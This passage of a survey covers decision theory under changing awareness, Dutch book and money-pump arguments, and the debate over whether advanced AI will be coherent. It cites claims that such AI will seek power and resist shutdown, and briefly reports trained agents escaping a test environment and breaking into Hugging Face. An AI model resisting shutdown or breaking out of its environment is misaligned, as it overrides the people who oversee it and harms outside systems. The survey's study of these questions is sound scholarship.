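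Binmore doesn't say what the agent should believe after thinking again. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives a partial answer for agents who discover new states or outcomes. In one of his examples, a planner must choose where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner's list of states is incomplete if he hasn't thought of a tsunami, and too coarse if he has thought of one but not of the directions it might come from.

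Dietrich's six axioms reduce to Savage's when the agent's awareness never changes. They imply that he maximises expected utility before and after each discovery, and that his utilities and probabilities change according to three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes he already had in mind may move to a new scale, but they keep their relative spacing.
- The probabilities of events he already had in mind keep their ratios.
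- Enough probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, never change.

Suppose the planner gives an earthquake a probability of 20%, a storm 30% and neither 50%, treating these as the only possibilities. He then thinks of a tsunami and gives it 10%, a figure the rules don't determine. Under the second rule, the other probabilities fall to 18%, 27% and 45%.

They also let his probabilities depend on how he describes an event. Dietrich imagines someone who considers a war between two countries fairly likely until she realises that one of them would have to attack first, and that neither is likely to. She might give the war a probability of 30% at first and later give each attack 5%. Someone could sell her a bet that pays £1 if there is a war for 30p, then buy it back for 10p after she realises this, leaving her 20p poorer whatever happens. But this isn't a money pump in the earlier sense, because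 she couldn't foresee how her view of the war would change. Dietrich also describes a stricter rule that prevents such changes, but to follow it she would have to take account of the two attacks before she had thought of them.

Keeping the ratios fixed is reasonable when a discovery gives the agent no evidence about the old possibilities, but discoveries often do give such evidence. For example, if the planner learns about tsunamis from a survey that finds an active fault offshore, he should also consider an earthquake more likely relative to a storm. He could first rescale his old probabilities and then update on the survey, but this assumes that he can separate the new idea from the evidence that came with it.

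### Artificial agents in an open environment

A program that calculates expected utility from one probability distribution and one utility function obeys the first five postulates, apart from rounding errors. It can evaluate constant acts because it can look up the utility of a six-egg omelette and multiply it by the probability of a rotten egg. But its designers had to supply the probabilities and utilities.

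When we infer a trained system's beliefs from its choices, we can't offer it impossible acts, and the prizes may not be worth the same to it in every state. Suppose a tester offers computing time as the prize, and the system finds computing time twice as useful when the servers are busy. If it thinks busy and idle servers are equally likely, it will bet as if busy ones were twice as likely. The tester could look for a prize that is worth the same to the system in every state, but she couldn't confirm from the bets alone that she had found one.

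An agent in an open environment can also influence the events it bets on. Suppose a program thinks that a server has a 40% chance of staying up overnight, or 100% if the program spends £5 on maintenance. It bets on the server going down when the prize is £1, but when the prize is £100, it pays for maintenance and bets on the server staying up. This violates P4. If maintenance were free, however, the program would bet on the server staying up at either prize, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it considered the server reliable even without maintenance. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that this kind of influence needn't conflict with Savage's framework. We therefore can't rely on violations of the postulates to detect it.

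The requirement of a small world is the hardest for such an agent to meet. A designer can add a state for "something not on the list". If the planner's software gives this state 10% and later adds tsunamis to the list, it can move 6 percentage points to them and leave every other probability unchanged, which satisfies Dietrich's second rule. But the software also needs a utility for outcomes that nobody has thought of yet, and its choices may depend heavily on that guess. If the designer sets this utility very low, the agent will avoid the unfamiliar situations where it would be most likely to find out what its list is missing.

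## Deriving probability and utility from exploitation alone

Savage derives probabilities and utilities together, but an agent can violate some of his postulates without being harmed. Exploitation arguments have usually covered either probability or utility, but not both at once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected-utility maximisation but assumes that the agent already has probabilities. The Dutch book argument derives probabilities but assumes that the agent already values bets by their expected utility. Demski pointed out that using each result to justify the other's assumption is circular, and he tried to derive both at once from how a bookie could exploit an agent.

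### What a Dutch book assumes

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is then worth 60p to her, and so is a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookie sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses 20p whether or not it rains. If her probabilities were 40% each, the bookie would buy the two tickets from her for 80p and collect £1.

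The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that if a bettor's prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the bettor would have no reason to think that correcting her prices would protect her from a guaranteed loss.

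Alan Hájek noticed that the argument also seems to work in reverse. The forecaster would be equally happy to sell both tickets at 60p each, which would earn her a guaranteed 20p. He solves this by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Then everyone takes any sure gain they are offered, but only people with inconsistent probabilities take a sure loss.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a price reveals a degree of belief. Consider a walker who gives rain a probability of 50%, values every pound equally and follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p². She would pay 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 25p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, but she would pay £1 for the pair. She would want at least 75p to issue either ticket herself. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, but her prices for the two tickets don't sum to her price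 for the pair. To read her beliefs from her prices, we would have to assume that she values a bet at its average payoff, which is what an argument for expected utility is supposed to prove.

### Beliefs and desires about the same propositions

Demski's starting point was Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent has both beliefs and desires about propositions. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. If A and B can't both be true,

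U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp, so the swim's value already depends on probabilities. If a swim with cramp has a value of −20, one without it has a value of 10, and the chance of cramp is 5%, the swim is worth 8.5. We could divide each case further, for example by whether the swimmer drowns. Jeffrey's theory therefore needs neither final outcomes nor constant acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* stresses that the theory also lets an agent assign probabilities to its own acts and leave out anything it considers impossible.

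Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that, if every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, preferences fit this theory when they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two further axioms. The first, Averaging, requires that if A and B can't both be true and the agent ranks A at least as high as B, then it ranks "A or B" no higher than A and no lower than B. Averaging is much weaker than Independence, because the agent never has to consider mixtures with arbitrary probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Averaging doesn't directly conflict with Allais's choices.

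A bookie can exploit someone who violates Averaging. Suppose a hotel guest prefers a garden view to a sea view, but prefers "a garden view or a sea view" to either. She has a garden room. The bookie charges her a penny to exchange it for "one or the other" and then reveals which room she has. Either way, she would rather have kept the garden room and the penny. Suppose instead that she likes "one or the other" less than either view. If she has "one or the other", she will pay a penny for a definite sea view, although by waiting she would have got a sea view or something better for free.

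The second axiom, Impartiality, is harder to motivate. Suppose a woman has entered a raffle and would like a blue mug and a green mug equally. She has a 30% chance of winning the blue mug, a 10% chance of winning the green mug and a 10% chance of winning a car, which she would like more than either mug. "I have won a blue mug or the car" is worse news than "I have won a green mug or the car", because the chance that she has won the car is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. The two pieces of news would be equally good only if the mugs were equally likely. Impartiality requires this test of whether two prizes are equally likely to give the same answer whichever third prize we use. If adding one prize that is better or worse than the mugs leaves the two pieces of news equally good, then adding any other prize must too.

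Broome notes that this explanation assumes the value of "a mug or the car" is an average weighted by probability, which is part of the theory that the axiom is meant to support. Jeffrey himself wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it". Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that Averaging alone allows preferences that cannot come from a probability and a utility function.

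Even with both axioms, the probabilities need not be unique. Suppose one person thinks sun and rain are equally likely and values sun at 1 and rain at −1. Another gives sun a probability of 75% and values sun at ⅔ and rain at −2. Both value the uncertain day at 0, and with matching adjustments to the probabilities and values of more specific propositions, they can have exactly the same preferences. Preferences determine unique probabilities only if utility has no upper or lower limit.

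### Demski's game with a bookie

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* replaces Impartiality with money and bets. An agent holds a proposition, a sum of money and contracts that each pay a fixed sum if some proposition is true. A bookie chooses what the agent holds at the start and then makes a series of offers. Each time, the agent picks from a set that includes what it already has, and if it is indifferent, the bookie picks for it. After the last offer, the bookie tests whether various propositions are true, and the contracts pay out.

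The agent regrets the game if it ends up with something no better than it would have had by refusing every trade. If it still holds its original proposition, Demski compares the two results under the same test outcomes. If it has traded for another proposition, that comparison may be unfair, because the trade may have caused those outcomes. In that case, the agent regrets the game only if its result is no better than *anything* that refusing could have led to. A generalised Dutch book is a strategy that the agent regrets however the tests come out, and strictly regrets in at least one case.

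Demski argues that an agent immune to such strategies has the following properties:

- Its choices from larger sets match its preferences between pairs. Otherwise it might hold B and choose A from a larger set, although it prefers B to A. The bookie could then sell B back to it.
- Its preferences are transitive. Otherwise the standard money pump would work on it.
- It satisfies Averaging, for the reason the hotel guest illustrates.
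- Its prices obey the laws of probability. Demski defines the probability of a proposition as the price of a contract that pays £1 if it is true, so a set of bets like the forecaster's applies directly.
- It gives every possible proposition a probability above zero. Otherwise it would give away a ticket for nothing, and might lose £1 with no chance of gaining anything.

The last step is Jeffrey's formula. Suppose A and B have probabilities of 20% and 30% and are worth £10 and £5 to the agent. "A or B" should then be worth (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5)/0.5 = £7, but suppose the agent values it at only £6. In Demski's proof, the agent starts with a debt of £10 if A is true and £5 if B is true, and pays up to 50p to owe about £6 if either is true. If A is true, this trade saves the agent about £4, which contradicts Demski's claim that the agent will regret it in every case.

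The proof therefore has a gap, which a different trade can fill. Suppose the agent holds "A or B" together with the two debts. Whichever is true, the debt exactly cancels its value, so the package is certain to be worth nothing. But if one of them is true, the chance that it is A is 40%, so the agent expects to owe £7 and values the package at −£1. It will therefore exchange the package for A with a debt of £10.50, which is worth −50p, and so take a certain loss in place of a package that was certain to be worth nothing.

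### What the game takes for granted

Demski assumes Completeness by requiring the agent to choose something from every set. Suppose an agent would buy the £1 rain ticket for up to 40p and sell it for 60p or more, but has no preference at prices in between. If it refuses every trade it doesn't actively prefer, nobody can exploit it by trading the ticket back and forth. But Demski's game treats its lack of preference as indifference and lets the bookie decide, so the bookie can sell it the ticket for 59p and buy it back for 41p.

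The argument for Transitivity is the simple money pump that a job candidate with foresight could escape. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* concedes that agents seem to forget their earlier choices and so can't fully understand the game they are playing. In John Quiggin's version of regret theory, which Demski discusses, the bookie has to keep all his earlier offers open, which blocks the money pump, although other exploitation arguments still work.

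The derivation depends even more on its assumptions about money. Adding the same sum to every option must never change the agent's choice, which excludes Mr Smith, for whom money would be worth half as much if his wife died. Small enough payments must leave strict preferences unchanged, and large enough ones must outweigh any preference. The agent must also value each contract independently of the others and of how much money it has.

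This last condition excludes the risk-weighting walker. A ticket for no rain is worth 25p to her if she has no other ticket, but 75p if she already has one for rain. Without the condition, the bookie couldn't guarantee himself a profit from her. Each trade would take her to a set of tickets and cash that she valued at least as highly as the last, and she never values a set that pays less in all weathers above one that pays more. Gustafsson's pumps against such agents include an offer after a chance event, whereas in Demski's game all the offers come first. So the rule for valuing contracts excludes her attitude to risk from the start, and the game doesn't show that this attitude leads to a sure loss.

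Demski was uneasy about how much he had to build into the game. He suggested that the argument might persuade a designer to give an agent coherent preferences, rather than persuade the agent to change the preferences it already has. But he found it unclear why the designer should pay special attention to these hypothetical games. That would depend on whether the agent deals in anything like the game's money, which the agent would have to value in the same way whatever else happened.

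### Infinite prices and infinitesimal probabilities

No ordinary sum could persuade the candy lover to accept a risk of death. Demski therefore allows infinite sums and infinitesimal ones, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. He proves that money of this kind can be added to any preferences over propositions without changing them. The agent compares infinite sums first, then the propositions, and then any smaller sums. This avoids restricting the agent's values, but nobody could pay the resulting prices.

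Probabilities may be infinitesimal too. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land on any of infinitely many points. Each point must have a probability above zero, but if that probability were an ordinary number such as one in a billion, the probabilities of two billion points would add up to 2.

For this reason, Demski's result doesn't include Continuity. We can give the candy lover a utility of 1 for one bar, 2 for two bars and minus infinity for death, as long as this "infinity" is a number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. She then accepts only infinitesimal risks of death for a second bar, because any larger risk lowers her expected utility by more than the bar raises it. She maximises expected utility in this extended sense, and no bookie can make her regret every result. Demski had hoped for a more interesting generalisation. He cites an earlier post in which Stuart Armstrong showed that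 immunity to a general kind of money pump is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without Continuity.

### The complete class theorem

Demski later considered the reliance on hypothetical bets a serious flaw. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) uses theorems that go back to the statistician Abraham Wald and apply to the decision an agent actually faces. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. With finitely many states and options, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

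One of Demski's examples has two states and three options:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 1 |

Neither of the other options dominates option 2, since each does worse in one state. But tossing a fair coin between options 1 and 3 does dominate it, with an average of 5.5 in both states. Option 2 is also never best on average. If the first state has probability p, option 1 is worth 10 − 9p and option 3 is worth 1 + 9p, and at least one of these is always 5.5 or more.

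To see why this holds in general, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the two states. Mixed policies fill in the spaces between the points. At any undominated point, we can draw a straight line that has every available policy on one side and every improvement on the other. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. Here, the undominated policies lie on the line from (1, 10) to (10, 1), whose slope corresponds to equal probabilities.

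Some of the probabilities may have to be zero. In a reader's example, a forecaster is penalised by the square of her error, and her policy is to give heads a probability of zero. No other policy dominates this one, because it alone scores perfectly if the coin lands tails. But it is optimal only for someone certain of tails, since anyone else would do better to report at least a small chance of heads. The example, which has infinitely many possible forecasts, led Demski to correct his statement of the theorem.

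The theorem needs no bookie, but it presupposes a good deal:

- Every result has a single score, so within each state the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, and the spacing between scores is meaningful.
- The agent can randomise, and it values a coin toss at its average score.
- The agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual.

Demski sketches a way to remove the second assumption by including the coin's result in the description of the state. But then the coin toss scores 1 in half of the states where option 2 scores 2, so the coin toss no longer dominates option 2. To recover averages, he relies on Marcus Pivato's theorem about separable preferences, but people who defend Allais's choices reject separability.

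The third assumption matters in a case Broome discusses, in which you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You get 5 if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only your twin is. If we treat your twin's choice as the state, being nasty dominates being nice. But suppose the two of you think so alike that you make the same choice 90% of the time. In Jeffrey's theory, being nice is then worth 4.5 and being nasty 1.6. Most people think you should still follow the dominance argument and be nasty, because your choice is only evidence of your twin's and doesn't cause it. Broome therefore defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of which news would be better, and not necessarily of what to do.

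The theorem also doesn't show that an agent believes the resulting probabilities. If we replace the two states with two people, the same proof shows that any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming the other maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights then represent each person's share of influence rather than beliefs. As a reader of Demski's post observed, the two people might have reached the policy by bargaining, without ever using the weights.

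### Agents that can't work everything out

Dutch book arguments also set a standard that no real agent can meet. An agent that gives a 50% probability to the trillion-trillionth digit of pi being even could lose for certain to a bookie who had worked out the digit, because the answer is mathematically fixed. Yet 50% seems the sensible estimate for an agent that can't do the calculation.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a weaker standard called logical induction. They imagine a market that sets a price for every mathematical statement and revises it each day. The prices meet the standard if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders may win limited amounts from the market's mistakes, but they can't keep exploiting a pattern that is easy to compute.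 For example, if a quick method could predict the digits of pi, the prices would eventually have to reflect its predictions.

Logical induction constrains beliefs but not preferences, so an agent could meet its standard and still have circular preferences. Demski hoped to relax his own game in a similar way for agents with limited computing power, but *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* leaves that for later work.

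## Whether advanced AI will satisfy the axioms

Demski hoped that the threat of exploitation might persuade a designer to give an agent coherent preferences. Stephen Omohundro had already used the same threat to make a prediction. In papers of 2007 and 2008, he argued that self-improving AI systems will come to maximise expected utility, because any other system has vulnerabilities that waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea well known, and people now call it the coherence argument:

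1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, someone can exploit the agent, or it will throw away something it values.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses.
3. Therefore, some utility function will fit its choices, and it will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the further assumption that knowing an advanced AI will satisfy the axioms would help us predict what it will do. People who use the argument to warn about AI need this assumption, because they go on to infer that the AI will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

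The losses needn't involve an exploiter. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on Arbital, describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could have bought the machine instead, saving two more lives and keeping $900,000. Setting aside options too large for what remains of his budget, unless his choices fit some consistent price per life, he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

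Something similar holds if Robert cares about age. Suppose he makes one decision that saves two children instead of eight 70-year-olds, and another that saves two 70-year-olds instead of one child. Together, these decisions save one more child and six fewer 70-year-olds than the alternatives. If he could have made half of the first tradeoff and skipped the second, he would have saved the extra child while saving only four fewer 70-year-olds.

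This is the most persuasive part of the case, since such waste means fewer lives are saved even if nobody is trying to exploit Robert. But it doesn't show that he ranks all his options. He could have a preferential gap between saving children and saving the elderly, and choose arbitrarily among the budgets that waste nothing. If the spending can be divided finely enough, his choices will still fit some exchange rate between the two groups.

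### Whether any theorem supports the first premise

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem implies that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose a plan that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. He went through the results that people had cited:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
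| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility theory | Any connection with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Constraints on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
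| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so mistook an argument against circular preferences for one that an agent must rank everything. He also overlooked Continuity. For choices under uncertainty, he relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, which assumes all the axioms except Independence.

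Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the coherence argument in 2018, thought Thornley had overstated his point, because all theorems have assumptions and plain English summaries usually omit some of them. Shah offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, which is negative if it would have to be paid to move. If nobody can make a profit by taking the agent on a round trip, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it must demand money to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out circular preferences. Shah had already noted that it assumes Completeness by giving the agent a price for every move.

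They agree about the mathematics, and both think the case for AI risk needs more than these theorems. They disagree about whether omitting Completeness was a harmless simplification. It was not harmless for predicting what AI will do, because an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid losses by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Bales rejects the first premise because there is no money pump for Continuity. He also doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid schemes that are nearly money pumps. An AI that considered some disaster infinitely bad would pay to make it less likely. But it might refuse a stranger who asked for £100 to prevent the disaster, because it would consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

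Bales leans the other way from Thornley on Completeness. He wants to model how AI behaves, not explain how it decides, and he suspects that the money pump works for that purpose. As Wentworth's objection to Petersen suggests, this may be right for a program that sticks to its arbitrary choices. But if the program chooses differently the next time, a model based on its earlier choices will make the wrong prediction.

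### What AI gains by being unexploitable

The case for the second premise is that developers put enormous effort into making AI systems capable. They keep the best systems and discard the rest, and they increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this work should gradually remove exploitability.

Bales replies that some organisations under heavy competitive pressure remain exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director has a consistent ranking. Successive governments in a democracy may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Apparently these faults do little harm, or the procedures have benefits that outweigh it. The comparison with AI has limits, because a country can't rewrite its constitution as easily as a company can retrain a program. But it shows that an incoherent decision-maker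 can survive competition for a very long time.

Intelligence might even make coherence harder. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One explanation is that a mind that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

The benefits of coherence are also smaller than they look. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods involved. Someone who can do all this can probably also lie to the AI, threaten it or trade on better information. Satisfying every axiom doesn't protect an agent from those methods. A developer with a limited budget might do better to teach a trading system more about the stock market than to remove the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

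Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks a weaker premise may still hold: AI will come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is much more plausible than the original premise, but it doesn't imply that AI will obey any particular axiom. For example, an AI could become very hard to exploit in financial markets and still have circular preferences about poetry.

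### Whether the conclusion rules anything out

Shah argued in 2018 that even if an AI maximises expected utility, we can't infer anything about its behaviour from that alone. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives each action 1 if the policy would choose it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises total utility. If an agent's actions can affect how long it keeps scoring, the utility must also stay at 0 after its first departure from the policy, or the agent might depart once in order to score for longer. In this sense, a program that always picks the option labelled "A" is a maximiser, and so is a robot that twitches at random.

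This is a more general form of the problem of relabelling outcomes. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline hasn't exploited a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and back if she wanted the trip.

Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of the axioms would then be irrelevant, leaving little except Transitivity. It would be strange if we could infer from Transitivity alone that AI will take over the world.

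Some defenders read the coherence argument as claiming only that if an AI pursues goals, it will do so by maximising expected utility. Shah does not dispute this claim, but it leaves open whether the AI will pursue goals.

Another reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. If it depends only on the final state of the world, an agent that pays to go round in a circle ends up worse off than if it had stayed put. The restriction can also help predict what agents will do. Suppose an agent can enter either a small room with one possible outcome or a hall that leads to three others. If we assign each of the four outcomes a utility at random from the same distribution, the best one lies beyond the hall three times out of four, so most such agents choose the hall, which leaves them more options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2021 result by Turner and colleagues that maximisers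 with a wide range of utility functions seek power over their environment.

But the prediction depends on restricting utility to states of the world. If utility can depend on every movement, an agent in the small room can twitch in as many different ways as an agent in the hall, so there are as many possible histories in the room as beyond the hall. Random utilities then no longer favour the hall. Shah replies that anyone who makes this restriction has to explain why an AI would care only about states of the world. Many ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise, concern what happens along the way.

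Another reply is that real systems need a compact rule for choosing actions, and pursuing a goal is one such rule. An agent that makes one of two observations at each of 100 steps could face about 10³⁰ different sequences, too many for any machine to store a separate response to each. But acting at random is also a compact rule, so the need for compactness doesn't show that a system will pursue a goal.

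In 2026 a critic of Shah argued that the construction misses the point because training rewards later results. Almost any training environment, the critic said, will penalise strategies that run in circles, so an AI won't acquire an overwhelming preference for circular histories. The critic added that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 would have been too incoherent to escape their test environment if they had had such preferences. Another contributor answered that this is a good argument for expecting AI to care about outcomes, but that the coherence argument needs it as a separate premise.

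That answer seems right. If developers reward systems for results, we should expect systems that pursue results, and we don't need a theorem about preferences to infer this. The break-in is good evidence that trained agents can work towards a distant result, but it is little evidence about whether they would make Allais's choices or rank every pair of options.

### Incoherence as a source of pressure

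Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence may still help predict what an agent does, because it may make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what it actually wants, not on what an observer could imagine it wanting.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, though we could instead suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

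Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to move once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, two programs that behave alike now may behave differently later if one contains a conflict that it can detect and resolve.

She also expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed. If an agent trades each red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. With a fixed rate, it wants nearly the same things as before and wastes less in getting them.

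These are reasonable guesses about agents that already have something like preferences and can revise them. Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although she adds that computers have quickly done other things that took us that long. It is also unclear whether contradictory preferences give an agent any reason to resolve them, since any resolution goes against one of them. And becoming more capable can compete with becoming more coherent for an agent's time. People who want to get more done usually look for money, allies or training, while people who want to sort out their desires may take a long holiday to think.

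### Training, markets and self-modification

Grace describes three ways pressure for coherence could act: an agent can reform itself, its makers can reform it or select for coherence, and more coherent agents can outcompete it. Each depends on how much harm a particular inconsistency does.

Suppose a developer chooses between two finished systems by their average scores. One has an inconsistency that lowers its score by 1% in one task out of 10,000, which reduces its average score by a millionth. If scores vary by about 1% from task to task, the developer needs roughly 100 million tasks before the random error in the average is as small as this loss. Reinforcement learning can work faster, because it adjusts behaviour in the tasks where the loss occurs, but it can't penalise a loss that never occurs in training.

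The makers' own preferences matter too. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and then your AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent, since it can regard a red ball on Tuesday as a different good. But you and the AI together have paid more than you needed to, so you have a reason to change the AI.

Competition may put less pressure on AI to satisfy the axioms than it seems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect agents who don't maximise expected utility, and by von Widekind (2008) on how such preferences can survive evolution. If one trader makes a dollar by leading a program through trades that leave it with the goods it started with, a rival can offer it the same goods on better terms, and traders can keep undercutting each other until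 little profit is left. A program that deals with a single powerful trader doesn't have this protection.

Bales explains why an AI that can rewrite itself or design its successor might hesitate to remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will sometimes pay to get A rather than C. The original AI regards this as paying for the worse option, and it would object similarly whichever preference it reversed. An agent with Allais's preferences would also expect a successor without them to take risks that the original agent dislikes. Either agent could instead build a successor that keeps its preferences and follows a policy of refusing losing trades.

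### Limits on computation

Coherence also takes computing power. Suppose Robert has 60 projects to choose from, each of which he must fund fully or not at all. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 36 years to check them all. Some problems have shortcuts, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a utility function can either maximise it approximately and tolerate some incoherence, or satisfy the axioms exactly and give up even approximate success at its original goal, like the program that always picks "A".

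A simple approximation shows how the incoherence arises. Suppose Robert's software has $10 million and funds projects in order of lives saved per dollar:

| Project | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million | 13 |
| 2 | $5 million | 10 |
| 3 | $5 million | 10 |

The agent funds project 1 and can't afford either of the others, so it saves 13 lives. If project 1 weren't available, it would fund the other two and save 20. It does worse when it has an extra option, which no maximiser would. The designer can easily fix this case by making the agent check more combinations, but with enough projects the checking will use more resources than it saves.

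Bales notes that an agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, although it then misses distinctions that might matter. It can also limit itself to approximating expected utility in the situations it is most likely to face. The theory can still be useful for predicting what such agents do, just as the laws of frictionless motion are useful for real machines. But a good approximation can still violate Independence or Transitivity in some situations, and we can't tell from the theorem which ones.

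Arbital says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that a powerful AI may still look coherent to us because it would presumably have noticed if it were going in circles in a way that humans could notice. This is a sensible default when an AI is much cleverer than its observers and both have the same information. But its developers may have better information, since they can restart it thousands of times from the same state and compare what it does, while each copy sees only its own choice. The AI may also know about an inconsistency and leave it alone because it isn't worth fixing.

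A system can be extremely capable in one area without having coherent preferences about everything. A commenter on *Contra strong coherence* observes that the program AlphaZero reliably wins at Go without being diverted by anything else. It does not seem to need preferences about the rest of the world.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes building general assistants that keep some of this narrowness. Suppose an assistant earns up to 10 points for answering an easy question and up to 4 for writing a difficult report. If it maximises its total across all its tasks, it has a reason to steer its user towards easy questions. Under the proposal, the assistant would rank two histories only if they contain the same tasks at the same times. It would still try to write the best report it could, but would have a preferential gap between a day of reports and a day of questions. This extends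 Thornley's idea about shutdown to every change of task. It also faces the same difficulty, that gaps alone may not stop an agent from giving something up to influence which task comes next.

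## How far today's language models satisfy the axioms

Researchers can test language models to partly check the prediction that capable AI will become coherent. They give a model the same choices many times, vary the order and wording of the options, and count how often its answers violate an axiom.

### Turning an axiom into a test

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with prompts for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The model answers "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and its score is the proportion of cases in which its answers comply with the axiom.

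| Axiom | Sample choice | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | Declining to compare them, or changing the choice with the order |
| Transitivity | Each pair from a set of three options | Circular choices |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance of $30 with $10 otherwise, as the chance rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points | Switching between the options more than once |
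| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two mixed with a third | Reversing the preference |

Across model families, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that didn't. But the tests are less demanding than the axioms. In the sample prompt for Independence, both options have a 33% chance of paying $10; otherwise the first pays $30 and the second pays $20. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise money. Anyone who likes money will pick the first option, including people who violate Independence by making Allais's choices.

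Two of Tak and colleagues' other experiments are more informative. In one, the small model Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, nearly always chose whichever of a gamble and a sure sum paid more on average, without being told to. A model that did the same with millions would turn down Allais's sure million, so it wouldn't make his pair of choices. In the other experiment, most models strongly preferred betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and black to betting on one with an unknown mix. This resembles Ellsberg's case, but the bets were all on red, so a model that considered red slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn would choose the same way without violating the sure-thing principle. To show a violation, a tester would also have to offer bets on black.

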